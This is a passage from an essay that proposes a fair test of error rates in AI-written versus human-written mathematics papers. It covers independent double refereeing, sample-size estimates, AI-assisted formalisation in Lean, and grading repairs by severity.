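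Before the referees start reading, the organisers should set the number of hours per paper and a severity scale that grades misprints, repairable gaps, broken proofs and false theorems separately. Otherwise a referee might judge the same gap more leniently in a paper that seems to come from a respected colleague than in one that seems to come from a machine.

Two referees should read each paper independently, which also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one referee finds serious errors in 20 papers and the other in 15, with 10 papers in common. The second referee found half of the first one's 20, and so probably found about half of all the faulty papers. That would make the total about 30, of which the two referees found 25. The true total is probably higher than 30, because referees, like spreadsheet inspectors, tend to miss the same errors. Planting a few errors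 in both sets of papers would also help check how many the referees miss.

The test would have to be large. If each side had 84 papers, the number in Bergman's reviews, and error rates were about a third, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Halving this margin would take 336 papers on each side, almost as many as OpenAI has problems. If two referees read each paper and each careful reading took a week, even the smaller test would take a total of 336 weeks of work, or about six and a half years.

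Formalising the papers would avoid much of this reading, and it has recently become practical. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and Quanta Magazine reports that by November the same job took 30 hours. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) contains instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

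For a fair comparison, the same AI system should work on both sets of papers with the same budget per page. It should start from the written text alone, even when OpenAI has supplied Lean code, because that code would give the AI manuscripts a head start. A system from another company would be better, since one of OpenAI's models might misread an argument in the same way as the model that wrote it.

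The organisers should record whether each proof passed as written, passed after a repair, failed because of a counterexample or remained undecided. An undecided proof may still be correct, because the budget may have run out or Mathlib may lack the necessary definitions. The organisers should also grade repairs by severity on the same scale as the referees. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. If the organisers counted every such error in the human papers but only withdrawals among the AI manuscripts, they would repeat the mistake of comparing a third with 0.4%.
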